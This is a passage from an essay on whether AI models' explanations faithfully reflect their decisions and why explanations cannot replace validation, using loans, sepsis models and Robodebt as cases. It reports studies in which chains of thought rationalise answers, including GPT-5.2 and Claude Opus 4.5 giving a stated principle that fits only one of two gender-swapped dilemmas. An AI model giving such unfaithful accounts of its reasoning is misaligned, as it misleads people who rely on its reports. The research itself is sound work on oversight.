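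To test whether the direction affects the model's answers as well as predicting them, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along it while the model was writing. Many answers flipped, more than with pushes of the same size in random directions. The reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One model normally reasoned correctly about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi, but when pushed it wrote that he was a basketball player and reached the opposite conclusion. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

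"Settled" is probably too strong a word for these early answers, which were strong leanings that contrary text could still overturn. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning with a deliberate mistake, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. The researchers also continued the pushes throughout the reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the model's state before the first word determined the answer by itself. The main models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. In a model trained for reasoning, pushes in either kind of direction rarely changed the answer.

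If the lender's model leans towards refusal as soon as it has read the application, its chain of thought about the applicant's debts may be a search for reasons to refuse. The chain of thought would be a rationalisation if the model would have written the same thing whatever had caused it to lean that way. The lender cannot tell whether this is so by checking that the written reasons came before the decision.

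### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

Tests with planted hints stop being informative once models no longer fall for the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that does not depend on tricking the model. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their experiment has four steps:

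1. A language model receives a record, such as a patient's details, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a similar case. For most of the datasets, this is another real record that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

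If A is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

(A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

The score is the improvement in the predictors' accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. That is an improvement of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which gives a score of about 0.35. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

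Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, incomes and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. They evaluated every model with five predictors and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible improvement | Highly misleading explanations |
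|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, achieving between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, bigger models did not reliably explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user were a better guide to what the model would do than the chain of thought it wrote before answering, perhaps because they were much shorter, at 135 words on average compared with 722.

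The last column of the table gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors guessed wrong, which was between 5 and 15 per cent depending on the model. The name "highly misleading" may be a little harsh, because this share can include explanations that simply failed to help predictors who would have guessed wrong anyway.

One example from Moral Machines is clearly rationalisation. A car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle fits only the first choice, whereas "spare the women" fits both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

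The average also hides large differences between subjects. Explanations delivered 43 per cent of the possible improvement on the diabetes records but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions clearly worse. The income records did not support the suspicion that models hide their use of race or sex. Highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, but no more common when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the explanations were no worse than usual at conveying the influence of race, though it does not show that the models ignored it.

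Some failures come from the model's inconsistency rather than from its explanation. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can approve an application and later refuse an identical one. Even a predictor that always guessed a model's most common answer could have gained only 78 per cent of the possible improvement for one Qwen model and 91 per cent for one Gemma model. The actual scores were about 35 per cent for both, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

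These results support a lender's use of explanations as rough guides to the model's behaviour across many applications. They are less reassuring for an individual applicant, who cannot tell whether her own explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average of this kind may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### Renaming two parameters

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start with a model's odd behaviour and look for its cause. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another model flagged unexpected behaviour, then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each instance, editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour returned.

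A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

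Gemma made the error because the inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused errors, in about 57 per cent of responses. Adding a comment that explained what the two inputs did hardly helped, and Gemma still got the range wrong about 73 per cent of the time. It typically traced each step of the arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that contradicted it. Nothing in those steps would have shown a reader that the names caused the error.

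Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools for reading a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, could consult one of the tools up to five times, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour.

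None of the tools improved the predictions. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the predictor scored 0.814 for Gemma from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Two other predictors did no better, and one fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever mentioned that the feature caused the behaviour. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judging model found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one conversation, Gemma used the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

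### Why the two results are compatible

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help people predict a model. This doesn't contradict the main negative result of Karvonen and colleagues, which concerns three tools that read activations. Mayne and colleagues did not test any such tools, and a model's own account could help even if these three do not.

Karvonen and colleagues report a result in an appendix that conflicts more directly with that of Mayne and colleagues. They asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and gave the answers to five predictors. Without special training, the models' explanations did not improve the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because one team studied decisions about records in tables and the other studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

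This seems plausible, though nobody has tested it by running both methods on the same cases. A patient's record has only a handful of features, so naming the two that the model relied on gives a predictor a lot of information, whereas a long conversation has hundreds of possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and explanations based on the usual causes of behaviour will be least accurate in such cases. Finally, Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors only the record and a yes-or-no answer, so an explanation could add more than it could for Karvonen and colleagues' predictors, who had already read the model's full response.

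A loan application looks more like a patient's record than a long conversation, which is encouraging for the lender. But applicants are most likely to ask for reasons when a refusal surprises them, and the results of Karvonen and colleagues may be the better guide to surprising decisions.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models' explanations are unreliable without training, developers could train models to give better ones. It is hard to know which explanation is correct, but a developer can instead change the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and train the model to predict the result of this counterfactual experiment.

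Karvonen and colleagues did this with two Qwen models, using about 37,000 examples for the smaller and 40,000 for the larger, then tested them on a task that was not in the training. Each prompt contained an internet forum post asking whether the poster had behaved badly, along with a user's opinion that the researchers had added. The task was to state whether the model's verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" every time. Afterwards it answered "yes" in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model never answered "yes" before training, and afterwards did so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

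An applicant needs to know the cause of a decision, and naming it is harder for a model than answering yes or no to a proposed cause. Training the models to write full explanations gave mixed results. The larger model became somewhat better at reporting that a hint had influenced its answer, while the smaller one did not improve. On new examples of odd behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they gave specific causes confidently and were often wrong. Training had made the explanations more detailed without making them reliable, which is worrying for anyone who hopes it will fix self-explanations.

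Because training changes a model, one trained on correct explanations of its behaviour may end up explaining how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed on some questions, so the original explanations no longer fitted there. On those questions, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time on three tasks, although it had been trained only on explanations of its original behaviour.

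Without the penalty, the effect reversed and the model explained its earlier version better. Guo and colleagues also altered activations inside the trained model and found that changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. This is better evidence of a real connection between the two than fluent text. They do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking, and they asked it about only one known influence at a time, such as a hint or the user's claimed role.

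### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Self-explanations might do more than LIME if models have *privileged access*, meaning information about their own workings that outsiders lack. Researchers have tested for this by comparing a model's account of itself with a second model's account of the first, and they have reached different conclusions.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse with these substitutes, and the share of possible improvement they achieved fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Claude 4.5. All five families showed a drop, so the models' own explanations carried some extra information, but the substitutes still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Apparently, any capable model that had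 seen the record and the answer could have supplied most of what the predictors learned.

Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as the names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. They take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. However, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internals rather than from self-knowledge as such.

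Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on identical data about one of the two, then asked each to predict how new edits would affect that model's behaviour. The other model predicted the effects as well as the model itself did, whichever of the two they were predicting. Li and colleagues had found that the same models did have an advantage in explaining themselves, but in a narrower task where the prompt contained a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may need more training data to appear across a wider range of behaviour.

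So a model may have some access to its own workings, but any measured advantage over another model in explaining its decisions is small. If the lender's model has given a reason for the refusal, asking it to explain itself again adds little more than asking a second model would. Agreement between the two would not show that the reason is right, since both may be relying on the same common beliefs about lending.

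### Predicting, narrating and explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that people often confuse. A model may predict a decision, produce a plausible rationale for it, or explain it, which requires evidence that its account tracks what shaped the decision. Wang is writing about language models that explain *human* decisions, as a chatbot would if a lender asked it to draft a letter about the loan officer's refusal. The chatbot would have no inside knowledge of the refusal, however good its letter was, and the same would be true if the formula had refused the loan.

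A system that predicts decisions accurately and then attaches persuasive reasons could pass many tests without explaining anything. Wang therefore asks anyone who claims an explanation to say exactly what it is supposed to explain, show that such a system would not have done equally well, choose a test that suits the claim, and limit the claim to the tasks tested. The second demand is the most useful for self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues made this comparison when they swapped in explanations from other models, and the models' own explanations scored a few points higher. By Wang's standard, that is weak evidence that self-explanations do explain, and it applies only to yes-or-no questions about short records.

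Barez and colleagues take a similar view of chains of thought. They would keep using these to communicate with people and monitor models, but would not treat them as sufficient explanations without further checks.

The lender can make such a check without looking inside the model. Suppose it runs the refused applicant's file 30 times unchanged and 30 times without the missed payment, and the model refuses her 28 times in the first set and 3 times in the second. The officer can then truthfully tell her that the missed payment made the difference, even if the model's explanation was about her debts.

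## Why an explanation does not validate a decision

A lender that runs an applicant's file through its model with and without a missed payment can truthfully tell her whether the missed payment changed the decision. But this test does not show whether people with a missed payment are less likely to repay a loan. The lender can learn that only from borrowers' repayment records, not from studying the model.

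Validation is evidence that a decision procedure performs its stated task correctly in the population where people use it. An explanation can't replace that evidence, because it can be clear and accurate even when the procedure gets most cases wrong.

### What the lender would have to check

Suppose the lender fits new weights to 5,000 past loans. It first needs to test the formula on other loans, because a model can match its training examples without learning anything useful, as the image networks trained on shuffled labels did.

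The test loans also have to resemble the ones the lender will decide on. A formula that predicts repayment among salaried office staff may fail among fruit pickers, whose income is hard to predict from one month to the next. Medicine has the same problem. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting and treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), models that do well in research settings can perform inconsistently elsewhere, because patients, medical practice and the quality of records differ between hospitals.

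The American software company Epic sells hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression with fixed weights, so the model added up weighted inputs much as the loan formula does. Researchers usually rate such models by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of version 1.

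One of these tests, reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a poor AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms.

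Version 2 is a large collection of decision trees that Epic's customers train on their own patients. This makes it much harder to read than a weighted sum, but its results are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The two versions were tested on different patients, so their figures don't measure the improvement exactly. The researchers also found that most alerts were still false and that performance varied a good deal between institutions, and they advise each hospital to run its own validation.

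A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

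The program's developer could have tested it on new patients in the hospitals that used it and found nothing wrong with its cost predictions. A patient it passed over could have received a true explanation, that her expected costs were too low. The fault was in treating cost as a measure of need. A lender would make the same kind of mistake if it checked its formula against late payments when its losses come from loans that people never repay.

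### The argument in steps

The case against accepting a decision because someone has explained it goes roughly like this:

1. A decision that rests on a prediction or a measurement is warranted only if there is evidence that the procedure predicts or measures correctly.
2. A faithful explanation reports how the procedure arrived at its output.
3. That report can be true of a procedure that does not work.
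4. So a faithful explanation does not, by itself, show that the decision is warranted.
5. Someone who offers it as grounds for accepting the decision, and would have offered it whether or not the procedure worked, is rationalising the decision.

The loan example shows why step 3 is true. The lender normally sees repayments only from people it approved, so it has no records of whether applicants who score 31 repay. Suppose that for one year it lends to everyone who scores 26 or more, then waits to see who repays.

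| Score | Loans made | Repaid in full |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 35 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 36 to 45 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 46 to 55 | 1,000 | 960 |

If a bad loan costs five times what a good one earns, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. By that standard, everyone in the table should get a loan. "31 is below 36" is still a true and complete explanation of why the formula turned the applicant down, but the refusal was unfounded. If only 700 people in the lowest band had repaid, the refusal would have had a basis, and the explanation would have been the same.

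The score in this example has some value, since people who score above 45 do repay more often, but the lender has put the cut-off in the wrong place. It could easily miss this if it tested only how well the score ranks people overall. The lender also needs enough loans to compare the bands. With 1,000 loans in each band, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points between two equally reliable groups, but with 50 it could easily produce a gap of 10, which the lender might take as proof that 36 was right.

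Step 5 needs care because "31 is below 36" did cause the refusal. If the applicant asks how the lender decided, the officer can give this answer without rationalising. But if she then asks why she should accept the result and the officer repeats it, the officer is using it in place of evidence about repayment that the lender may never have collected. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's national academy of sciences, similarly warns that plausible explanations could mislead people about how effective a system is.

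Faithfulness and validation can therefore come apart in both directions.

| | Someone has validated the procedure | Nobody has validated the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | A lender finds that people below 36 default far more often, and tells an applicant that her 31 is below 36 | An agency divides a person's annual income by 26, tells her so, and claims a debt from her |
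| The explanation is unfaithful | A hospital uses a thoroughly tested scan reader, but illustrates its results with maps that ignore the model | The second lender refuses everyone in one postcode, has never checked whether they repay, and blames their income |

Most people would rather be the hospital's patient, who has a misleading picture but probably the right diagnosis, than the person with the debt, who has a true account of a worthless calculation. But an unfaithful map could still do harm if a doctor relied on it to overrule a correct result.

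### Robodebt

The agency in the table is real, although the explanations it gave people were often less clear. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The amount a person could claim depended on their earnings each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

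Take someone who earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported while on benefits | – | A$0 |
| What the averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She reported her income correctly, but she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to zero, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500 when she owes nothing. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the system then invited recipients to supply evidence that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, the agency demanded the money.

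Anyone who can divide by 26 can follow this procedure, so it passes Lipton's tests for a transparent model. It fails as a measurement because it assumes that people on benefits earn the same amount all year. An article on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, whose author also wrote an expert report on the scheme, compares that assumption with official data for 2010 to 2019. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable across the year for fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit. Most of the others had large swings in income. More than 90 per cent had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight.

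These figures show that the assumption was false for nearly everyone, but they don't give the share of debts that were wrong, because some people sent in payslips and the agency recalculated. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found its results "frequently inaccurate". The law also required the government to have a proper basis for each debt, even if the amount was correct. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this. The settlement covers some people whose recalculated debt equalled or exceeded what the government had taken, so averaging sometimes came close enough to a real debt, but the method could not show when it had.

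In late 2014, before the scheme began, policy advisers in the department responsible for benefits pointed out to officials that averaging did not match the legislation and that a debt calculated that way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. In 2017, Australia's Ombudsman concluded that the system followed legislative and policy requirements. That conclusion was wrong, and even a correct finding of compliance would not have shown that the debts were accurate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

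A validation study would have been simple. The government could have taken a few hundred people with complete payslips, calculated their debts from the payslips and by averaging, and counted how often the results agreed. Officials had used averaging before, but relatively seldom, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. An occasional estimate that the recipient accepts needs less evidence than a rule used to make demands of hundreds of thousands of people.

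Deanna Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. She said it was "really obvious" that the system had averaged her income over the whole year. Her court case led the government to concede that her debt was unlawful. The court found that nothing before the decision-maker could support the conclusion that she owed a debt, and called that conclusion "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

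### The asthma rule

Amato's case also raises an objection to the argument. She spotted the fault because she understood the calculation, so explanations must be able to help us judge whether a procedure works.

In a better-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program produced readable rules, including one that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care they received made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment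 that was keeping them alive.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later built additive models, the kind Koike criticises for their jagged curves, in which an expert could see the effect of asthma and remove it.

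This is a strong objection, because ordinary testing would not have found the problem. New patients with asthma at the same hospitals would also have gone to intensive care, so the model's predictions for them would have been accurate. But those predictions were about who would die under the usual treatment, and the hospital needed to know who would die if treated at home. A trial that let the model make the decisions would have revealed the difference, but perhaps only after some patients had died, whereas reading the rules revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

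So an explanation can be good evidence *against* a procedure. It is much weaker evidence in favour, because a reader who finds nothing absurd has learned only that the model matches what she already believes. The loan formula would pass any expert's inspection because higher income raises the score and debts and missed payments lower it, yet its weights are invented. Readers also have to know enough to recognise an absurdity. Every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, but few people could say whether a missed payment should lower the score by eight points or three.

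The objection also depends on the explanation being faithful. If a post-hoc method had omitted asthma, the hospital would have been reassured when it should have been worried. This is a reason to prefer readable models where they are accurate enough, as Rudin recommends, and still to test them.

### One applicant and the average

Validation also has a limit, because it concerns groups rather than individuals. Suppose the lender's experiment had come out the other way and only 700 of the 1,000 people scoring 26 to 35 had repaid. The lender would have good evidence for its threshold, but the refused applicant could still say, perhaps correctly, that she would have repaid.

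*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) connects the usual answer to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. Under this idea, a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, and an individual result is justified if people applied the procedure consistently. The standard example is a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. But the defendant can also appeal and argue that something went wrong in her own case.

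An applicant would need an explanation to make that argument. If her missed payment is a clerical error, her true score is 39, and evidence about people who score 31 does not apply to her. The explanation tells her which record to check. It can also show that she is unlike most people in her band. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 had missed a payment only because their bank made a mistake, and 95 of those repaid. Of the other 900, 605 (67 per cent) repaid. An applicant who could show she belonged to the smaller group would have a good case for a loan.

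But the lender needs repayment records for the smaller group before it can know this. The explanation identifies the relevant fact about her, but only evidence about other borrowers shows how much that fact should count. The objection therefore shows that explanations do something important that validation can't, but not that they can replace it. Good average accuracy also doesn't establish a single correct answer for her, since another formula that is equally accurate overall might approve her.

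### When there is no outcome to check

Some decisions never produce a result that would show whether they were right. In the loan example, the lender doesn't see whether some applicants would have repaid, but only because it refused them. It can find out by approving a random sample of people below the threshold and accepting some losses. A court could hardly release a random sample of dangerous defendants to find out what they would do.

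In other cases the decision changes the outcome. If a lender charges people with low scores a higher interest rate, more of them may default because of the rate, making the score look more accurate than it is. Buijsman notes more generally that accuracy is hard to establish in social settings, because a system's outputs often change the situation they are meant to measure.

Other decisions do not predict a fact. Suppose a council gives flats to the applicants with the most points, and awards points for overcrowding, illness and time on the waiting list. Following up the tenants could not show whether the council had chosen the people who most deserved a flat. Such decisions cannot be validated by their predictive accuracy, so step 1 of the argument covers only decisions that rest on a prediction or a measurement.

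Even in such cases, telling someone "you had 40 points and the last flat went to someone with 45" does not show that the points are fair. To show that, the council has to justify its rule, for instance by defending its choice to count illness more heavily than waiting time, and people can disagree with that justification. How good the justification is does not depend on whether anyone explains individual decisions. An auditor could also test parts of the procedure, by checking whether the council records illnesses correctly and whether two officers who assess the same family separately give it the same number of points.

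Robodebt concerned past income rather than a future event, but it does not belong in this group because a payslip can show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

### Would validation be enough by itself?

Some philosophers and doctors conclude that we should worry less about explanations. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain and prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that where medicine does not understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can hurt patients, because the less accurate model misses diseases and leads to unnecessary tests for other people.

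In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly doubt that current methods can tell a doctor whether to trust a model's output for a particular patient. A heat map might highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing which feature there influenced the output, and the doctor is likely to assume it was the one she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals, though they still see a use for explanations when developers audit a model.

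Buijsman describes two other arguments for the same position. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without understanding the model, much as the auditor of the second lender counted refusals by postcode. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors may trust a system that comes from a reliable process, even if they cannot see how it works. Their idea of reliability covers more than test scores. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on some set of pictures, but it would still be unreliable in their sense, because expert knowledge gives no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. This is sensible, but it still requires some explanation, since somebody has to know that the program is using faces.

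Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because staff may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews had help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, but they were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, no better than people working alone. He adds that mistakes are harder to correct when nobody knows why they happened, so an opaque system may improve more slowly once in use.

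The experiment is good evidence that testing a model in isolation is not enough, but I think it supports wider validation more than it supports explanations. If a hospital wants to know whether its patients will do better, it should test the model and the doctors together and compare them with doctors working alone. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it. He also acknowledges that the common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, although some explanations designed for a particular task have helped.

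He also has a reason for wanting explanations that does not depend on results. People have an interest in being able to speak up for themselves and plan their lives, and a procedure that never gives reasons makes this difficult even if it is always right. London's comparison with aspirin is less persuasive outside medicine, because a lender's refusal takes something away from the applicant, while aspirin takes nothing away from the patient.

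Buijsman proposes using opaque models where nobody will need to explain their outputs. He describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims its model scores highly enough. Employees decide the other claims without the model, so anyone whose claim is rejected can hear an employee's own reasons. The lender could likewise let a model approve the strongest applications and leave the rest to loan officers.

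The refused applicant would then get an explanation from the officer who made the decision, but she would still need to know whether the officer's judgement is any good. If the people officers refuse would have repaid as often as the people they accept, the officers' reasons, like "31 is below 36", explain a refusal without justifying it. The lender would have to collect the same repayment records to find out.

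## What operators, decision-makers and affected people need to be told

Repayment records would help the lender's managers decide whether to keep their formula, but they would not help the applicant find out whether she really missed a payment, or help the loan officer decide what to do if she disputes it. Ranking people by expertise, then giving experts a full account and everyone else a simpler one, is common but works badly, because someone can know a great deal about one part of a decision and almost nothing about another.

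### Expertise is not one scale

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates four groups on their technical knowledge and their knowledge of the domain, meaning the field in which people use the system, such as medicine or lending. Developers rate high on technical knowledge and low on domain knowledge, while operators are the other way round. Auditors are in the middle on both. People affected by the decisions, such as patients and bank customers, rate low on both.

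Using two ratings is better than using one, but the last pair of ratings is doubtful. A patient who has managed her diabetes for thirty years may know more about it than a junior doctor, and the refused applicant could be an accountant. Dhar and colleagues offer their groups as guidance and accept that one person can belong to several. Still, a designer who relied on these ratings would have little reason to consult patients.

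Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, classify people's knowledge by type and subject instead of placing it on a scale. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from someone's own life, including their values. Each type can be about machine learning, the field the data describes, or the "milieu", their word for the setting and society in which people use the system. This gives nine combinations. They used these to sort the people described in 58 papers on interpretable machine learning. Fifteen papers mentioned people with formal knowledge of machine learning and 23 mentioned people with instrumental knowledge of it, but only two mentioned personal knowledge of it, such as a researcher's intuition about what makes a good explanation.

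Knowledge can also carry over from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI, but already knew from experience with other clinical technology that a model's output would sometimes be wrong. They could also suggest cases to test it on.

For a decision about one person, four subjects matter most: machine learning, the domain, the institution that makes the decision, and the person's own circumstances. Suresh and colleagues do not list the last two separately, but the institution fits under milieu and the circumstances under personal knowledge. Suppose the same data scientist built two models, one that a hospital uses to recommend operations and one that a benefits agency uses to pick out claims for checking.

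| Knowledge of | Surgeon | Data scientist | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Little theory, but long experience of tests that give false alarms | A great deal | Probably little |
| The domain | Years of training and practice in surgery | What each column of the data contains, but not always what it means in practice | Perhaps the benefit rules in detail, after years of claiming |
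| The institution | Who can overrule her and how long a second scan takes | Perhaps only the people who ordered the model | Which office answers the phone, but not how its staff decide |
| The affected person's circumstances | What the patient tells her and the records show | A row of figures | When she worked, what she earned and when she was ill |

Claimants know less than data scientists about the model but more about their own circumstances. In the Robodebt scheme, Deanna Amato recognised that the system had averaged her income because she knew which months she had worked. The agency could not have learned which months those were from her annual tax figure. So a good explanation shows a claimant the figures she is best placed to check, even if she knows little about models.

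### What each role has to decide

Suresh and colleagues also object that schemes based on roles confuse what people know with what they need. For example, people who live with a system's decisions may be the first to notice its mistakes, though researchers usually treat finding faults in a model as a developer's job. Lawyers and activists may want to contest decisions about other people. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone in a role needs the same things. Roles are still useful because each comes with a decision to make, and some information cannot help with that decision, however clear it is.

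To decide whether to rely on a system's output, an operator needs to know which kinds of case the system often gets wrong, which inputs nobody has checked, which relevant facts it leaves out, and what she can do if she disagrees with it. A nurse in Michigan using the first version of Epic's sepsis model needed to know that most of its alerts were false, and that the absence of an alert was poor evidence that a patient was well.

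A single figure for overall accuracy does not help a decision-maker much, because if a system is right 90 per cent of the time, she still has to work out which tenth of its outputs to distrust. A list of the inputs it used can make this harder. Suresh and colleagues describe interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which doctors felt they had to know which clinical features a model used before they could explain its predictions to patients. The doctors first made sense of the predictions themselves, which Suresh and colleagues call "rationalizing". A doctor who learns that a model used age and blood pressure can nearly always think of a reason they would matter, whether or not the prediction is right.

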